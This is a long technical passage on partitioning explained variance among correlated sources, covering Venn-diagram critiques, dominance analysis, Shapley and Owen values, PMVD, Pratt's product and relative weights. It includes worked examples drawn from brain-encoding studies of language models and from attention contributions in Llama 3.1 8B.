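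Negative shared variance is common enough to matter. *What makes domain knowledge difficult*, a study of why some quiz questions are harder than others, cites a review that found signs of suppression in a third of publications in psychology journals. Methodologists disagree about whether suppression is a real effect or a product of unstable regressions on highly correlated sources. The quiz study found suppression and treated it as real because cross-validated regression, ridge regression and several other methods gave consistent results. Similarly, a negative component in hidden states deserves attention if it persists on held-out documents and in a document bootstrap.

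### Negative values from estimation error

Held-out scoring can also produce negative components even without suppression. Some researchers therefore set negative R² values to zero before calculating the components, as *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance of Audio Models* (2025) does. This can change the sign of the shared variance. If source A has a held-out R² of 0.30, source B has −0.02 and both together have 0.29, the shared variance is −0.01. Setting B's R² to zero makes it +0.01, while B's unique variance stays at −0.01.

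*Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) found negative unique variances when predicting brain activity during video games. Each of two models received one prompt about reasoning and another about action, and the resulting internal representations were the two sources. For the action model, the unique variance of reasoning was −6% to −14% of the joint explained variance in all seven brain regions in one comparison.

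A redundant source has a unique variance of zero, and a value below zero can only come from estimation error. The paper instead describes reasoning as "actively redundant" in the parts of the brain where its unique variance is negative. These negative values also distort the other percentages, which must add up to between 106% and 114% for the total to be 100%.

### The case against Venn diagrams

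Researchers often draw the components as two overlapping circles, with the shared variance as the overlap. Xiang and colleagues argue that this picture is misleading, most obviously because an area cannot represent a negative component. The picture also cannot show a source that lowers held-out R².

Another of their examples shows that circles can mislead even when every component is zero or positive. The target and the two sources have four values each:

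target = (2.73, 1, 0, −1)

source 1 = (1, 0, 1, 0)

source 2 = (1, 0, 1, 1)

The two sources have a cosine similarity of 0.82. Source 1 explains 39.4% of the target's squared length, source 2 explains 10.6%, and together they explain 50%, which is exactly the sum of the two. The shared variance is therefore zero, and the circles in a Venn diagram would not overlap, as if the sources had nothing in common.

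Source 2 has a coefficient of +0.58 when it is alone in the regression and −1 when source 1 is also included, a change that the circles don't show. It adds 10.6% in both cases but predicts different things. The two amounts happen to be equal because redundancy and suppression cancel out. Suppression can also occur when the shared variance is positive. If the sources in the two-source example had a correlation of 0.9, their shared variance would be 0.242, but source 2 would have a negative coefficient despite its positive correlation with the target.

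Xiang and colleagues conclude that variance is "not a fixed quantity of the data that can be decomposed". They suggest drawing the target as an arrow and each regression's prediction as the target's projection onto the sources in that regression. If the target has length 1, the squared length of the projection is the regression's R². This drawing can show suppression because it doesn't have to represent anything as an area.

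Xiang and colleagues propose fitting every combination of sources and comparing the whole family of models to decide which sources are present in the data. They tested this on simulated brain data from 20 people. Judging a source by what it explains alone produced false positives, because a source with no effect can be correlated with one that has an effect. There were false negatives when a source was judged by how much explained variance the full model loses without it. In one simulation, the data contained only source D, an interaction of sources A and B that was correlated with both. The second method missed D because the other sources could largely replace it. Choosing the best model for the whole group of people, or averaging over models with Bayesian weights, gave more reliable results.

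These objections to the picture are convincing, but they do not invalidate the components, which are still measurable differences between R² values. Unique variance is the drop in R² when a source is removed from the full regression. Shared variance is the R² a source adds when entered first minus the R² it adds when entered last, which for source 1 is 0.360 − 0.163 = 0.197. It is positive when the sources can partly replace each other and negative when each is more useful with the other present. The simulations by Schultheiß and colleagues support this use of partitioning.

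The numbers can still be reported, but a table or a bar chart with negative bars presents them better than overlapping circles. Claims about what two sources have in common need evidence beyond the shared variance, such as the correlation between the sources and the signs of their coefficients.

### Semantic features: 88% or 52%

Two 2026 studies of language models and the brain show how much the choice of component can affect a conclusion. Both predict the brain activity of people listening to stories.

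*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, published in May, used a sparse autoencoder to rewrite hidden states of GPT-2 XL as 16,384 features per layer. GPT-4 sorted the features into five categories, and two annotators checked a sample. One semantic feature, for example, responds to physical objects such as dogs and houses, and one syntactic feature responds to relative pronouns such as "who" and "which". "Prediction" features follow the model's uncertainty about the next word. The study then predicted the brain activity of eight people from each category alone and from all the features together. For layer 24, it reports these values:

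| Category | R² alone | Unique variance |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 0.081 | 0.048 |
| Syntactic | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Prediction | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Lexical | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Other | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| All five together | 0.092 | |

Semantic features account for 88% of the captured variance if they enter first (0.081 / 0.092), which measures how well they would do by themselves. They account for 52% if they enter last (0.048 / 0.092), which is the share that no other category can replace. The abstract's figure of 94% is a ratio of correlations (0.285 / 0.304), and squaring it gives the same 88%.

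The 88% should be compared with a baseline, because any large set of features predicts some of the variance. Randomly chosen features with the same total activation variance as the semantic ones reached a correlation of 0.213, or an R² of about 0.045. By the same measure, they would account for 49% of the captured variance. Semantic features clearly do better, but by much less than the 88% alone suggests.

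The 52% is also open to some doubt. All the non-semantic features reached a correlation of 0.189, which squares to 0.036. Subtracting this from 0.092 would give semantic features a unique variance of 0.056, or 61%. The difference may come from averaging over locations in the brain, since squaring an average correlation usually gives a different result from averaging the squared correlations.

The study calls the remaining 28% shared variance, which it calculates by subtracting the sum of the unique variances, 0.066, from 0.092. For two sources, that remainder is the shared variance. But five categories have 31 components, so the remainder is the sum of 26 overlaps, some of which may be negative.

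Semantic features explain 0.081 alone and 0.048 uniquely, so the 15 overlaps that involve them add up to 0.033. This is more than the whole remainder of 0.026, so the other 11 overlaps, which involve only non-semantic categories, must add up to −0.007. A simpler comparison gives the same result. Adding the other four categories to the semantic features raises R² by 0.011, but the unique variances of those four add up to 0.018. Rounding could account for at most 0.003 of the gap. The rest must come from suppression or from errors in the estimates.

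The study's figures can't support its suggestion that the 28% reflects interactions between semantics and syntax. This remainder does not show which categories overlap, and an overlap is not an interaction. The regressions also did not test for an interaction, because they had no terms for the product of a semantic and a syntactic feature.

An appendix averages each category's increase in R² over 1,000 orders of entry and attributes 65% of the explained variance to semantic features. These averages should add up to the full model's R² of 0.092, but they only reach 0.083. The semantic average of 0.054 is 59% of 0.092.

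### A language model and 65 semantic properties

With only two sources, there is a single overlap, so the remainder contains no other overlaps. Kolling and Toneva (October 2026) used this simpler design in *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations*. One source was the hidden state from layer 15 of Llama 2 7B. The other was SCRIBE, which scores each content word in context on 65 properties, such as whether it relates to faces, motion or fear. Each score is the average of scores from four language models.

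They fitted three regressions for each location in the brains of seven people: one on Llama's hidden states, one on SCRIBE and one on both. Nine stories served for training and another for testing. The averages over the whole brain were:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Llama alone | 0.039 |
| SCRIBE alone | 0.028 |
| Unique to Llama | 0.011 |
| Unique to SCRIBE | 0.0007 |
| Shared | 0.028 |

The shared variance is 98% of what SCRIBE explains but only 71% of what Llama explains. Llama's hidden state predicts almost everything that the 65 properties predict about the brain, and it explains a further 0.011 of the variance. This unique variance may partly come from context, because Llama had at least 256 preceding words and SCRIBE had a window of ten tokens.

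It is less certain that the shared 71% reflects meaning. The method adds up the word scores within each brain scan, so scans with more content words tend to score higher on every property. Llama's hidden states may also contain information about speech rate. Adding the number of words per scan as a third source would show how much of the overlap word count accounts for.

All these values are squared correlations between predicted and actual brain activity. On held-out data, they are usually higher than the R² defined earlier, because a correlation ignores errors in the scale and average level of the predictions. Squaring also turns a negative correlation into positive explained variance.

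Kolling and Toneva tested the components by shuffling blocks of the data 1,000 times and recalculating the partition each time. The shared variance was significant in every region. Shuffling breaks the link between the brain and both sources at once, so the test rejects the idea that neither source predicts the brain. It does not test whether two sources that both predict the brain overlap, so the result is consistent with Legendre's statement that the overlap cannot be tested.

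They also removed the 65 properties one at a time and refitted the regressions. Removing "Number" had the largest effect, but it lowered the shared variance by only about 3%. The effects were small because the properties predict each other. Their median variance inflation factor is 5.3, which means that the other 64 properties predict about 81% of the variance of a typical property.

Removing the 20 most important properties together reduced the shared variance by 27%, although the reductions from removing each one separately add up to only 17%. When only one property was removed, others still in the regression could explain some of the same variance. Anyone who judged the properties one by one would therefore have concluded that hardly any of them matter.

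## Averaging over all orders with dominance analysis and the Shapley value

Variation partitioning leaves shared variance unassigned. Researchers who want a single number per source can instead calculate the sequential shares for every possible order of entry and average them. In the two-source example, source 1 adds 0.360 when it enters first and 0.163 when it enters second, so its average share is 0.262. Source 2 adds 0.250 when it enters first and 0.053 when it enters second, for an average of 0.152. Apart from rounding, the averages add up to the joint R² of 0.413, because the shares in each order do.

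Averaging gives each source its unique variance plus half of the shared variance of 0.197. With more sources, it divides each component of the partition equally among the sources that share it. The division is equal because any single order assigns a component to whichever of its sources enters first, and each of them enters first equally often.

In Nalborczyk's example with three sources, source 2 has a unique variance of 0.014, but this equal division gives it an average share of 0.077. About four fifths of that share is variance that other sources also predict.

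### Complete, conditional and general dominance

The psychologist David Budescu proposed this average in *Dominance Analysis* (1993) as a way to rank predictors by importance. But one source can have a higher average than another and still add less in some of the regressions. Azen (2000), in *Inference for Predictor Comparisons*, a dissertation that Budescu supervised, therefore compared pairs of sources at three levels. In 2003, Azen and Budescu gave these levels the names that researchers now use:

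- Source A completely dominates source B if A raises R² by more than B does, whichever other sources are already in the regression.
- A conditionally dominates B if A's average increase is larger for every number of sources already in the regression.
- A generally dominates B if A's average over all those numbers is larger.

Complete dominance implies conditional dominance, which implies general dominance, but the reverse implications don't always hold. Suppose a coordinate of the hidden state correlates 0.6 with a topic score, 0.5 with a genre score and 0.4 with position. Topic and genre correlate 0.8 with each other, and position is uncorrelated with both. The table shows how much each source adds on average.

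| Sources already in the regression | Topic | Genre | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.360 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| one | 0.236 | 0.126 | 0.160 |
| two | 0.111 | 0.001 | 0.160 |
| Average of the three rows | 0.236 | 0.126 | 0.160 |

Topic completely dominates genre because topic adds 0.360 and genre adds 0.250, whether or not position is already in the regression. Topic dominates position only generally, because it adds more than position when genre is not in the regression but less when genre is. Position generally dominates genre, although genre explains more by itself. The bottom row alone gives the ranking topic, position, genre, but does not show that two of the three comparisons depend on which other sources are in the regression.

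With only three sources, conditional and complete dominance are equivalent. Topic adds more than position when each enters last exactly when it adds more to genre alone, and that is the only comparison left after the first row. Conditional dominance therefore differs from complete dominance only when there are four or more sources.

In real data, a predictor's contribution can vary widely with its order of entry even when the ranking is clear. CRAN's *Conceptual Introduction to Dominance Analysis*, a guide to an R package, predicts the fuel economy of cars from their transmission, number of cylinders and number of carburettors. The number of cylinders completely dominates the other two predictors. It adds 0.417 to R² on average, but 0.726 when it enters first and only 0.108 when it enters last.

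Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, does not recommend the most detailed form of dominance analysis, arguing that it ignores causal structure and that the effort would be better spent on a model that includes it. That is fair for the full list of pairwise comparisons, which quickly becomes confusing. But a table like the one above is short and takes almost no extra work once the subset table exists.

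Dominance analysis of a hidden state has many targets, one for each coordinate. *Comparing Predictors in Multivariate Regression Models* (Azen and Budescu, 2006) extends the method to several targets at once and shows that if one predictor dominates another for each target separately, it is not guaranteed to dominate for all the targets together. Azen and Budescu recommend the joint analysis to researchers who want to account for correlations among the targets.

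The vector R² ignores those correlations and avoids the discrepancy in one direction. It is the variance-weighted average of the coordinates' R² values, so a source that adds more than another in every coordinate also adds more overall. For the same reason, a source's average share for the whole hidden state is the same weighted average of its shares for the coordinates.

### Why LMG and the Shapley value give the same shares

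Statisticians call the average LMG, after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who described it in their 1980 textbook. With p sources there are p! orders, but many of them lead to the same calculation. If S is the set of sources that enter before source i, the order within S doesn't affect how much i adds, and neither does the order of the sources after i. Exactly |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! orders have the set S ahead of i, where |S| is the number of sources in S. The average is therefore

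share of i = sum over all S without i of [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [R²(S and i) − R²(S)].

With three sources, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one source, and 1/3 for the set with two. Applying these weights is the same as averaging within each row of the dominance table and then averaging the rows, so general dominance and LMG give identical shares.

The same formula gives the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's joint payoff among its members. Here the members are the sources, and the payoff of each subset is its R². As Grömping recounts, Stufken pointed out in 1992 that hierarchical partitioning is a Shapley value.

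The formula works with any number assigned to each subset, such as a change in the network's output under ablation. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* describes which properties make the result interpretable. The measure should be zero when there are no sources, because the shares add up to the full model's value minus the empty model's value. It should also never fall when a source is added, which ensures that no share is negative. Held-out R² can fall when a source is added, so a useless source may get a small negative share.

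### What the axioms assume about credit

Averaging is only one way to combine the results from different orders. Huettner and Sunder (2012), in *Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit according to Shapley and Owen*, defend it with three axioms. Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all three, so anyone who accepts the axioms has to accept the shares it assigns.

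The first condition, efficiency, requires the shares to add up to the joint R². It assumes that all the variance the sources jointly explain should be divided among them, including variance not attributable to any single source. Someone who prefers to report shared variance separately rejects this condition.

Monotonicity requires that if a source increases R² by at least as much in one data set as in another, for every subset of the other sources, its share is at least as large in the first data set. A source's share can therefore depend only on its own increases in R², because if these are the same in both data sets, neither share can be smaller than the other, so the two are equal.

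Under this condition, every subset counts as relevant evidence. For example, topic's share depends partly on how much topic adds to a regression on position alone, even if nobody would use that regression to explain the hidden state. Huettner and Sunder acknowledge that the Shapley value assumes all the smaller regressions provide useful information.

Under equal treatment, two sources get the same share if replacing one with the other never changes R². This assumes that only R² matters. If topic and the current word were interchangeable in this sense, they would have to get equal shares, even though writers usually choose their topic first. Huettner and Sunder suggest that analysts with causal knowledge could restrict the set of regressions. For example, a researcher might average only over orders in which topic comes before the current word, while letting position enter anywhere. This would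 be a compromise between using a single order and using all of them, but it would no longer satisfy equal treatment.

### Dividing a product: attention in Llama 3.1 8B

Shapley shares can also divide credit among factors that are multiplied together. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, studied how much each token contributes to the output of an attention layer. An attention head computes a vector for each token, called the value vector, and adds these vectors up after multiplying each by its attention weight. They define a token's contribution to the layer's output as

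contribution = attention weight × relative norm × alignment.

The relative norm is the length of the value vector divided by the length of the layer's output, and alignment is the cosine similarity between the two. If a token has an attention weight of 0.5, a relative norm of 0.4 and an alignment of −0.2, its contribution is 0.5 × 0.4 × −0.2 = −0.04, so it slightly opposes the output. The contributions of all tokens and heads to one output add up to 1.

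Cunningham and Muça Cirone calculated contributions in Llama 3.1 8B on educational web text. They then tested how well each factor, and each product of two factors, predicts the contribution. They reported the first token separately because it is an attention sink, meaning that it attracts a lot of attention although it carries little content. The R² values were:

| Factors multiplied | All tokens | First token | Later tokens |
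|---|---|---|---|
| attention weight | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| norm | 0.000 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| alignment | 0.036 | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| attention weight, norm | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| attention weight, alignment | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| norm, alignment | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

The paper does not calculate Shapley shares, but they follow from these values. The product of all three factors is the contribution itself, so its R² is 1. For norm among all tokens, the formula gives

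(0.000 / 3) + (0.489 − 0.055) / 6 + (0.020 − 0.036) / 6 + (1 − 0.305) / 3 = 0.301.

The same calculation for the other factors and groups gives these shares:

| Factor | All tokens | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| attention weight | 0.471 | 0.155 | 0.707 |
| norm | 0.301 | 0.186 | 0.076 |
| alignment | 0.227 | 0.659 | 0.217 |

Across all tokens, norm gets 30% of the credit although it explains nothing by itself. More than three quarters of that credit comes from orders in which norm enters last and completes the product. Norm is informative only in combination with the other factors, because a long value vector has little effect if its attention weight is close to zero, and it can push the output in either direction depending on its alignment.

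The order of entry matters mainly because the factors multiply, and much less because they are correlated. Attention weight adds 0.055 if it enters first and 0.980 if it enters last, but the strongest correlation Cunningham and Muça Cirone found between the logarithms of the factors was only −0.29, between attention weight and norm.

The shares for the first and later tokens fit the paper's conclusions. The first token's contribution depends mostly on the direction of its value vector and hardly on how much attention it gets. For later tokens, attention weight matters most, followed by alignment.

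Alignment has a larger share than norm when the first token and later tokens are analysed separately, but a smaller share when all tokens are analysed together. The first token receives 71% of the attention weight on average but makes only 14% of the contribution, and its value vectors tend to be short. Attention weight alone is therefore a poor predictor across all tokens, and multiplying it by norm raises R² from 0.055 to 0.489. Much of norm's 30% share probably reflects this difference between the first token and the rest.

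Unlike the shares in the earlier examples, these come from fits that each have a single predictor, the product of the chosen factors. Adding a factor replaces that predictor instead of adding another, so the regressions are not nested and R² can fall. Alignment alone explains 0.036 of the variance among all tokens, but its product with norm explains only 0.020. A regression with alignment, norm and their product as separate predictors would explain at least as much variance as alignment alone on the data used to fit it. The shares therefore measure only how much each factor improves the prediction when the factors left out are treated as constant.

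The shares are at least stable across texts. Cunningham and Muça Cirone repeated the fits on GSM8K, a collection of mathematical word problems. Among all tokens, the same calculation gives 0.475 for attention weight, 0.306 for norm and 0.219 for alignment. No share in either group changes by more than about 0.015.

### What happens when a source has copies

A researcher's list of sources often includes several versions of the same thing, such as word frequencies from two collections of text. Treating all sources equally then favours whatever the list contains more than once.

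Suppose a researcher adds an exact copy of source 1 to the two-source example. The copy adds no information, so the joint R² remains 0.413. Source 2 still adds 0.250 if it enters before both copies and 0.053 otherwise, but it now enters first in only a third of the orders instead of half. Its share falls to 0.250 / 3 + 0.053 × 2/3 = 0.119. More copies reduce it further:

| Versions of source 1 | Share of each version | Their combined share | Share of source 2 |
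|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.262 | 0.262 | 0.152 |
| 2 | 0.147 | 0.294 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.321 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.034 | 0.342 | 0.071 |

As the number of versions grows, source 2's share approaches its unique variance of 0.053 and the versions' combined share approaches 0.360, as if source 1 always entered first. Each individual version, however, seems less important. With four or more versions, each has a smaller share than source 2, although each predicts the target better by itself.

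Near-copies have almost the same effect, so the problem can arise even when the data are prepared correctly. If a researcher describes topic with one score and vocabulary with ten overlapping scores, vocabulary will tend to get more of the variance the two share.

### The Owen value

The Owen value solves this problem if the researcher can say in advance which sources belong together. It averages only over orders in which the members of a group enter one directly after another. If a and b are the two versions of source 1, and 2 is the other source, the allowed orders are

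a, b, 2

b, a, 2

2, a, b

2, b, a.

The excluded orders are (a, 2, b) and (b, 2, a). Source 2 now enters first in half of the orders, and its share returns to 0.152. The two versions get 0.131 each, so their combined share returns to 0.262.

Huettner and Sunder give axioms for the Owen value that closely resemble those for the Shapley value. The main additional axiom requires two groups to get equal shares if replacing one whole group with the other never changes R². They also show that a group's total equals its Shapley share when each group is treated as a single source. A researcher who only needs group totals can therefore add or remove each group from the regression as a block, as with the indicator columns for the current word.

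They applied the method to the hourly wages of 850 German men. Their regression included work experience in years and its square, because wages rise with experience and then level off. Treating these as two unrelated sources would favour experience over marital status, which needs only one column. With each set of indicator columns counted as one source, the regression has 11 sources in seven groups. Grouping reduces the number of orders from 39,916,800 to 120,960.

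The regression had an R² of 0.501. Education and cognitive ability together accounted for 33% of this, region 16%, firm size 15%, time with the current employer 14% and work experience 11%. The 90% bootstrap confidence interval for education and ability was 14% to 20% of the total variance in log wages, and it did not overlap with that of any other group. The intervals for experience and time with the employer did overlap, so it is unclear which of the two has the larger share.

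However, grouping sources can change the shares of those outside the group. If sources 1 and 2 in Nalborczyk's example form a group, the share of source 3 rises from 0.17 to 0.18 because the average is now over the orders of two items, the group and source 3, instead of three separate sources. The change is small here, but it can be large when a group has many members. It seems best to group sources that measure the same property and to report how the shares change under other reasonable groupings.

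### The case against equal division

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, reject the Shapley value for ordinary regression problems, partly because it averages over every smaller regression, most of which fit the data badly and interest nobody.

The other reason concerns identical sources. Suppose the target equals β times source 1 plus noise, source 1 has a variance of 1, and the other d − 1 sources are exact copies of it. Each source then has a Shapley value of β²/d. If β² is 0.36 and d is 100, the Shapley value of source 1 is 0.0036, although the target was defined to depend only on source 1 and noise.

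Their alternative starts from LOCO, short for "leave out covariates", which measures how much the prediction error rises when a source is left out. Dividing this increase by the target's variance gives the source's last-in share, which goes to zero as the source becomes more correlated with the others. Decorrelated LOCO calculates the same increase for hypothetical data in which the source keeps its own distribution but is independent of the other sources.

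In a linear regression, the result is the squared coefficient times the source's variance. In the two-source example, sources 1 and 2 would get 0.218 and 0.071 however strongly they correlate, provided their coefficients stay the same. These values don't add up to the joint R² of 0.413 because they leave out the cross term of 0.124.

When the sources are identical, decorrelated LOCO gives source 1 the full β², but with an infinitely wide confidence interval. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider this appropriate because no amount of data can show which of several identical sources matters.

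Grömping uses the same fact to defend equal division. If sources are perfectly correlated, the data contain no information about differences between them, so equal shares are reasonable. The shares also approach equality gradually as the correlation rises, which Grömping describes as a precaution against uncertainty about the true model.

The two sides largely agree about what the data can show. Verdinelli and Wasserman's example is persuasive because it stipulates that source 1 is the one that matters, but a researcher with real data would not know this. Equal division is a sensible summary of that ignorance as long as readers recognise it as one. However, a share of β²/d can have a narrow confidence interval, which readers could mistake for good evidence that the source is unimportant. An infinitely wide interval avoids this misreading, as does reporting the combined share of the identical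 sources, which is β² under either version of the Shapley average.

Decorrelated LOCO has a practical weakness because it requires predictions for combinations of sources that rarely or never occur. If the sources are word and grammatical class, for example, it requires a prediction of the hidden state for "the" as a verb. In simulations with 10,000 cases, Verdinelli and Wasserman's most general version produced confidence intervals that contained the true value between 0% and 88% of the time, depending on the setting and the type of regression. Versions that assume a simpler relation between source and target usually did better, but none was reliable in every setting.

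### PMVD: weighting the orders by the data

Verdinelli and Wasserman mention weighting the smaller regressions by how well they predict. Feldman had proposed a related rule in 2005, called proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD). In *A Theory of Attribution* (2007), Feldman objects that the Shapley value can make a source look important only because it is correlated with sources that belong in the model.

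In the earlier example with an exactly measured topic score, word frequency adds nothing once topic is in the regression, yet its Shapley share is 12.5% of the joint R². Feldman's exclusion axiom requires a share of zero.

PMVD achieves this by giving more weight to orders in which the first sources leave little for the later ones to explain. After each step except the last, we subtract the R² reached so far from the joint R². The weight of an order is proportional to 1 divided by the product of these differences.

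In the two-source example, entering source 1 first leaves 0.053, and entering source 2 first leaves 0.163. The weights are proportional to 1/0.053 and 1/0.163, so the first order gets 75.4% and the second 24.6%. The shares are then

source 1: 0.754 × 0.360 + 0.246 × 0.163 = 0.312

source 2: 0.754 × 0.053 + 0.246 × 0.250 = 0.102.

With two sources, PMVD divides the joint R² in proportion to their unique variances. The frequency score in the example has zero unique variance, so its share is also zero.

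Feldman shows that a few general conditions on how to weight the orders leave only two rules, the Shapley value and PMVD. One condition is that adding a source that doesn't overlap or interact with the others must not change how the method weights their orders. The Shapley value follows if every source that adds something in some order should get credit, while PMVD follows if a source that adds nothing when it comes last should get none. An earlier paper by Feldman relates the two rules to equal and proportional division, the two usual models of fairness.

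Huettner and Sunder point out that PMVD violates monotonicity. Suppose we replace source 2 in the two-source example with one that explains 0.397 by itself and raises the joint R² to 0.560. Source 1 still adds 0.360 if it enters first and 0.163 if it enters second, so its Shapley share remains 0.262. Its PMVD share falls from 0.312 to 0.252, only because the other source now explains more.

PMVD handles copies without grouping them. If source 1 has an exact copy, whichever version enters second adds nothing, and PMVD gives weight only to orders in which one of the two comes last. This reduces to the original calculation with two sources, so source 2 keeps its 0.102 and the two versions of source 1 together keep 0.312.

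The division between near-copies is much less stable, because it depends on the tiny amount each adds after the other. This probably helps explain why, in Grömping's simulations with four sources and 500 samples per setting, PMVD shares varied considerably more from sample to sample than LMG shares when the sources were positively correlated. PMVD shares varied less for sources whose true coefficient was zero and, in most cases, slightly less when correlations were moderately negative, but LMG was more stable overall.

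When one source had a much larger coefficient than the others, stronger correlations made the LMG shares more equal but had far less effect on the PMVD shares. In such cases, PMVD puts most of its weight on very few orders. In one of Grömping's examples, three sources have coefficients of 4, 1 and 0.3, and neighbouring sources have a correlation of 0.5. A single order, from the largest coefficient to the smallest, gets 83% of the weight. The PMVD shares are then close to those from a sequential regression with an order determined by the data.

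Grömping finds exclusion reasonable for prediction, since a source with a coefficient of zero adds nothing when all the others are available, but less convincing for questions about causes, as in the earlier causal diagram where source 1 acts only through the other sources. Grömping therefore recommends PMVD only if exclusion is essential, and LMG if the shares are meant to have a causal interpretation. Using both can be instructive, though in many applications they rank the sources similarly. In Grömping's later analysis of fertility in 182 Swiss provinces, both ranked education first, but PMVD gave it a larger share.

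Exclusion is also of limited use for hidden states because it requires accurate measurement. If the topic score has a reliability of 0.5, word frequency's PMVD share rises from 0% to 18% of the joint R². That is still below its Shapley share of 28%, but PMVD, like the Shapley value, now attributes variance from topic to word frequency.

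## What happens when shares must add up to the total

The Shapley value and PMVD produce shares that add up to the joint R² by averaging over the orders in which sources can enter the regression. Other rules produce such shares from a single regression, and if the target is itself a sum, no regression is necessary. An exact sum is easy to achieve because any division of the total adds up to it, but the rules divide the total differently.

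### Pratt's product

A linear regression's prediction is a sum with one part per source: b₁ times source 1 plus b₂ times source 2. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with this prediction, so the variance of the prediction equals its covariance with the target. If the target has a variance of 1,

R² = Cov(prediction, target) = b₁ Cov(source 1, target) + b₂ Cov(source 2, target).

Pratt's product assigns each term to its source. With standardised variables, the share is the coefficient times the correlation:

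source 1: 0.467 × 0.6 = 0.280

source 2: 0.267 × 0.5 = 0.133.

This is equivalent to giving each source its own squared coefficient plus half of the 0.124 cross term, so source 1 gets 0.218 + 0.062.

Hoffman proposed the product, largely because it adds up to R², and Pratt later showed that it is the only rule that satisfies a certain set of axioms. Two of these axioms distinguish it from every other rule Grömping reviews.

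Suppose the target is the sum of three scores, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the others, and a researcher merges two of them into one source. Pratt's axiom on merged sources requires the merged source to get twice the share of the remaining one. The product satisfies this, giving 67% and 33%, but the Shapley shares are 61% and 39%. Grömping finds the axiom plausible only for uncorrelated sources, because the covariance between the merged source and the remaining one should affect the division.

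The other axiom requires a group's share to stay the same when a researcher recodes its columns without losing information. This makes the product insensitive to copies. If source 1 has an exact copy, the two split the coefficient of 0.467 arbitrarily, but their combined share remains 0.280 and source 2 keeps its 0.133. In the same situation, the Shapley share of source 2 fell from 0.152 to 0.119.

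The main objection is that the product can be negative. If the two sources in the example had a correlation of 0.9, their coefficients would be 0.789 and −0.211, and their shares would be 0.474 and −0.105. Source 2 predicts a quarter of the variance by itself, but its share is negative because the regression uses it to correct source 1. With these correlations to the target, source 2's share is negative whenever the correlation between the sources is above 0.833. At a correlation of 0.9, the Shapley shares would be 0.239 and 0.129.

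Grömping rejects the product for this reason, as many others have. *In defense of Pratt's variable importance axioms* (Thomas, Kwan and Zumbo, 2018) replies that the product is the only measure in Grömping's review with both a theoretical definition of importance and a simple method of estimation and inference. According to Grömping, the product's advocates agree that negative products are abnormal and that researchers should find their cause before ranking the sources. That seems sensible for any rule, since the negative coefficient is there even when the shares don't reveal it.

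### The product on held-out text

Pratt's products add up to R² only if the errors are uncorrelated with the prediction. Least squares guarantees this on the training data but not on new documents. Ridge regression doesn't guarantee it on either.

Suppose a ridge penalty halves both coefficients in the two-source example. The products become 0.140 and 0.067, which add up to 0.207, but the prediction's R² is 0.310. The general formula for a target with a variance of 1 is

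R² = 2 Cov(prediction, target) − Var(prediction),

and the two terms on the right no longer reduce to one.

Hentschel (2026), in *Feature Importance for Predictive Accuracy*, divides this general formula instead. If part j is a source's coefficient times the source, its contribution is

Cov(part j, target) + Cov(part j, error).

In the ridge example, the contributions of 0.210 and 0.100 add up to 0.310. With least squares on the training data, the second covariance is zero, so the contributions reduce to Pratt's product. The contributions are averages over cases, so Hentschel can calculate their standard errors without resampling. For text, a researcher would have to calculate them from document totals.

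A source's contribution can be negative here either because its part of the prediction moves against the target or because it pushes predictions further in a direction where they are already wrong. Hentschel stresses that a negative contribution depends on how the parts combine and need not reflect a defect in the source.

Hentschel reports that Pratt's product and a Shapley decomposition of fit coincide for least squares on the training data. This holds when the Shapley value keeps the full regression's coefficients in every subset, because Pratt's product also evaluates one fixed regression. In the two-source example, source 1 then explains 0.342 by itself and adds 0.218 to source 2, for an average of 0.280, which equals its Pratt share. The usual Shapley decomposition estimates new coefficients for each subset, so source 1's coefficient can capture part of source 2's contribution when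 source 2 is absent. The resulting shares are 0.262 and 0.152, compared with 0.280 and 0.133 for Pratt's product.

### Johnson's relative weights

Relative weights avoid negative shares by replacing the correlated sources with uncorrelated ones. The psychologist Jeff Johnson proposed them in 2000 as a fast approximation to general dominance. Others had already found the same rule, including Genizi in *Decomposition of R2 in Multiple Regression with Correlated Regressors* (1993).

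The calculation begins by finding new variables z₁ and z₂ that are uncorrelated, have a variance of 1 and are as close as possible to the original sources. Picture the sources as two arrows. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and uncorrelated variables are 90 degrees apart, so the closest pair lies 15 degrees outside the sources on either side. This gives

source 1 = 0.966 z₁ + 0.259 z₂

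source 2 = 0.259 z₁ + 0.966 z₂.

The new variables correlate 0.520 and 0.378 with the target. Their squared correlations, 0.270 and 0.143, add up to the joint R² of 0.413 because the variables are uncorrelated. Some researchers stop here and use these two values, called CAR scores, as the shares of sources 1 and 2. But z₁ differs from source 1, and the difference grows as the correlation between the sources gets stronger.

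Relative weights therefore return the credit to the sources in proportion to the squared coefficients above, 0.933 and 0.067:

source 1: 0.933 × 0.270 + 0.067 × 0.143 = 0.262

source 2: 0.067 × 0.270 + 0.933 × 0.143 = 0.152.

These are the Shapley shares. With two sources the two rules always agree, but with three or more they generally don't.

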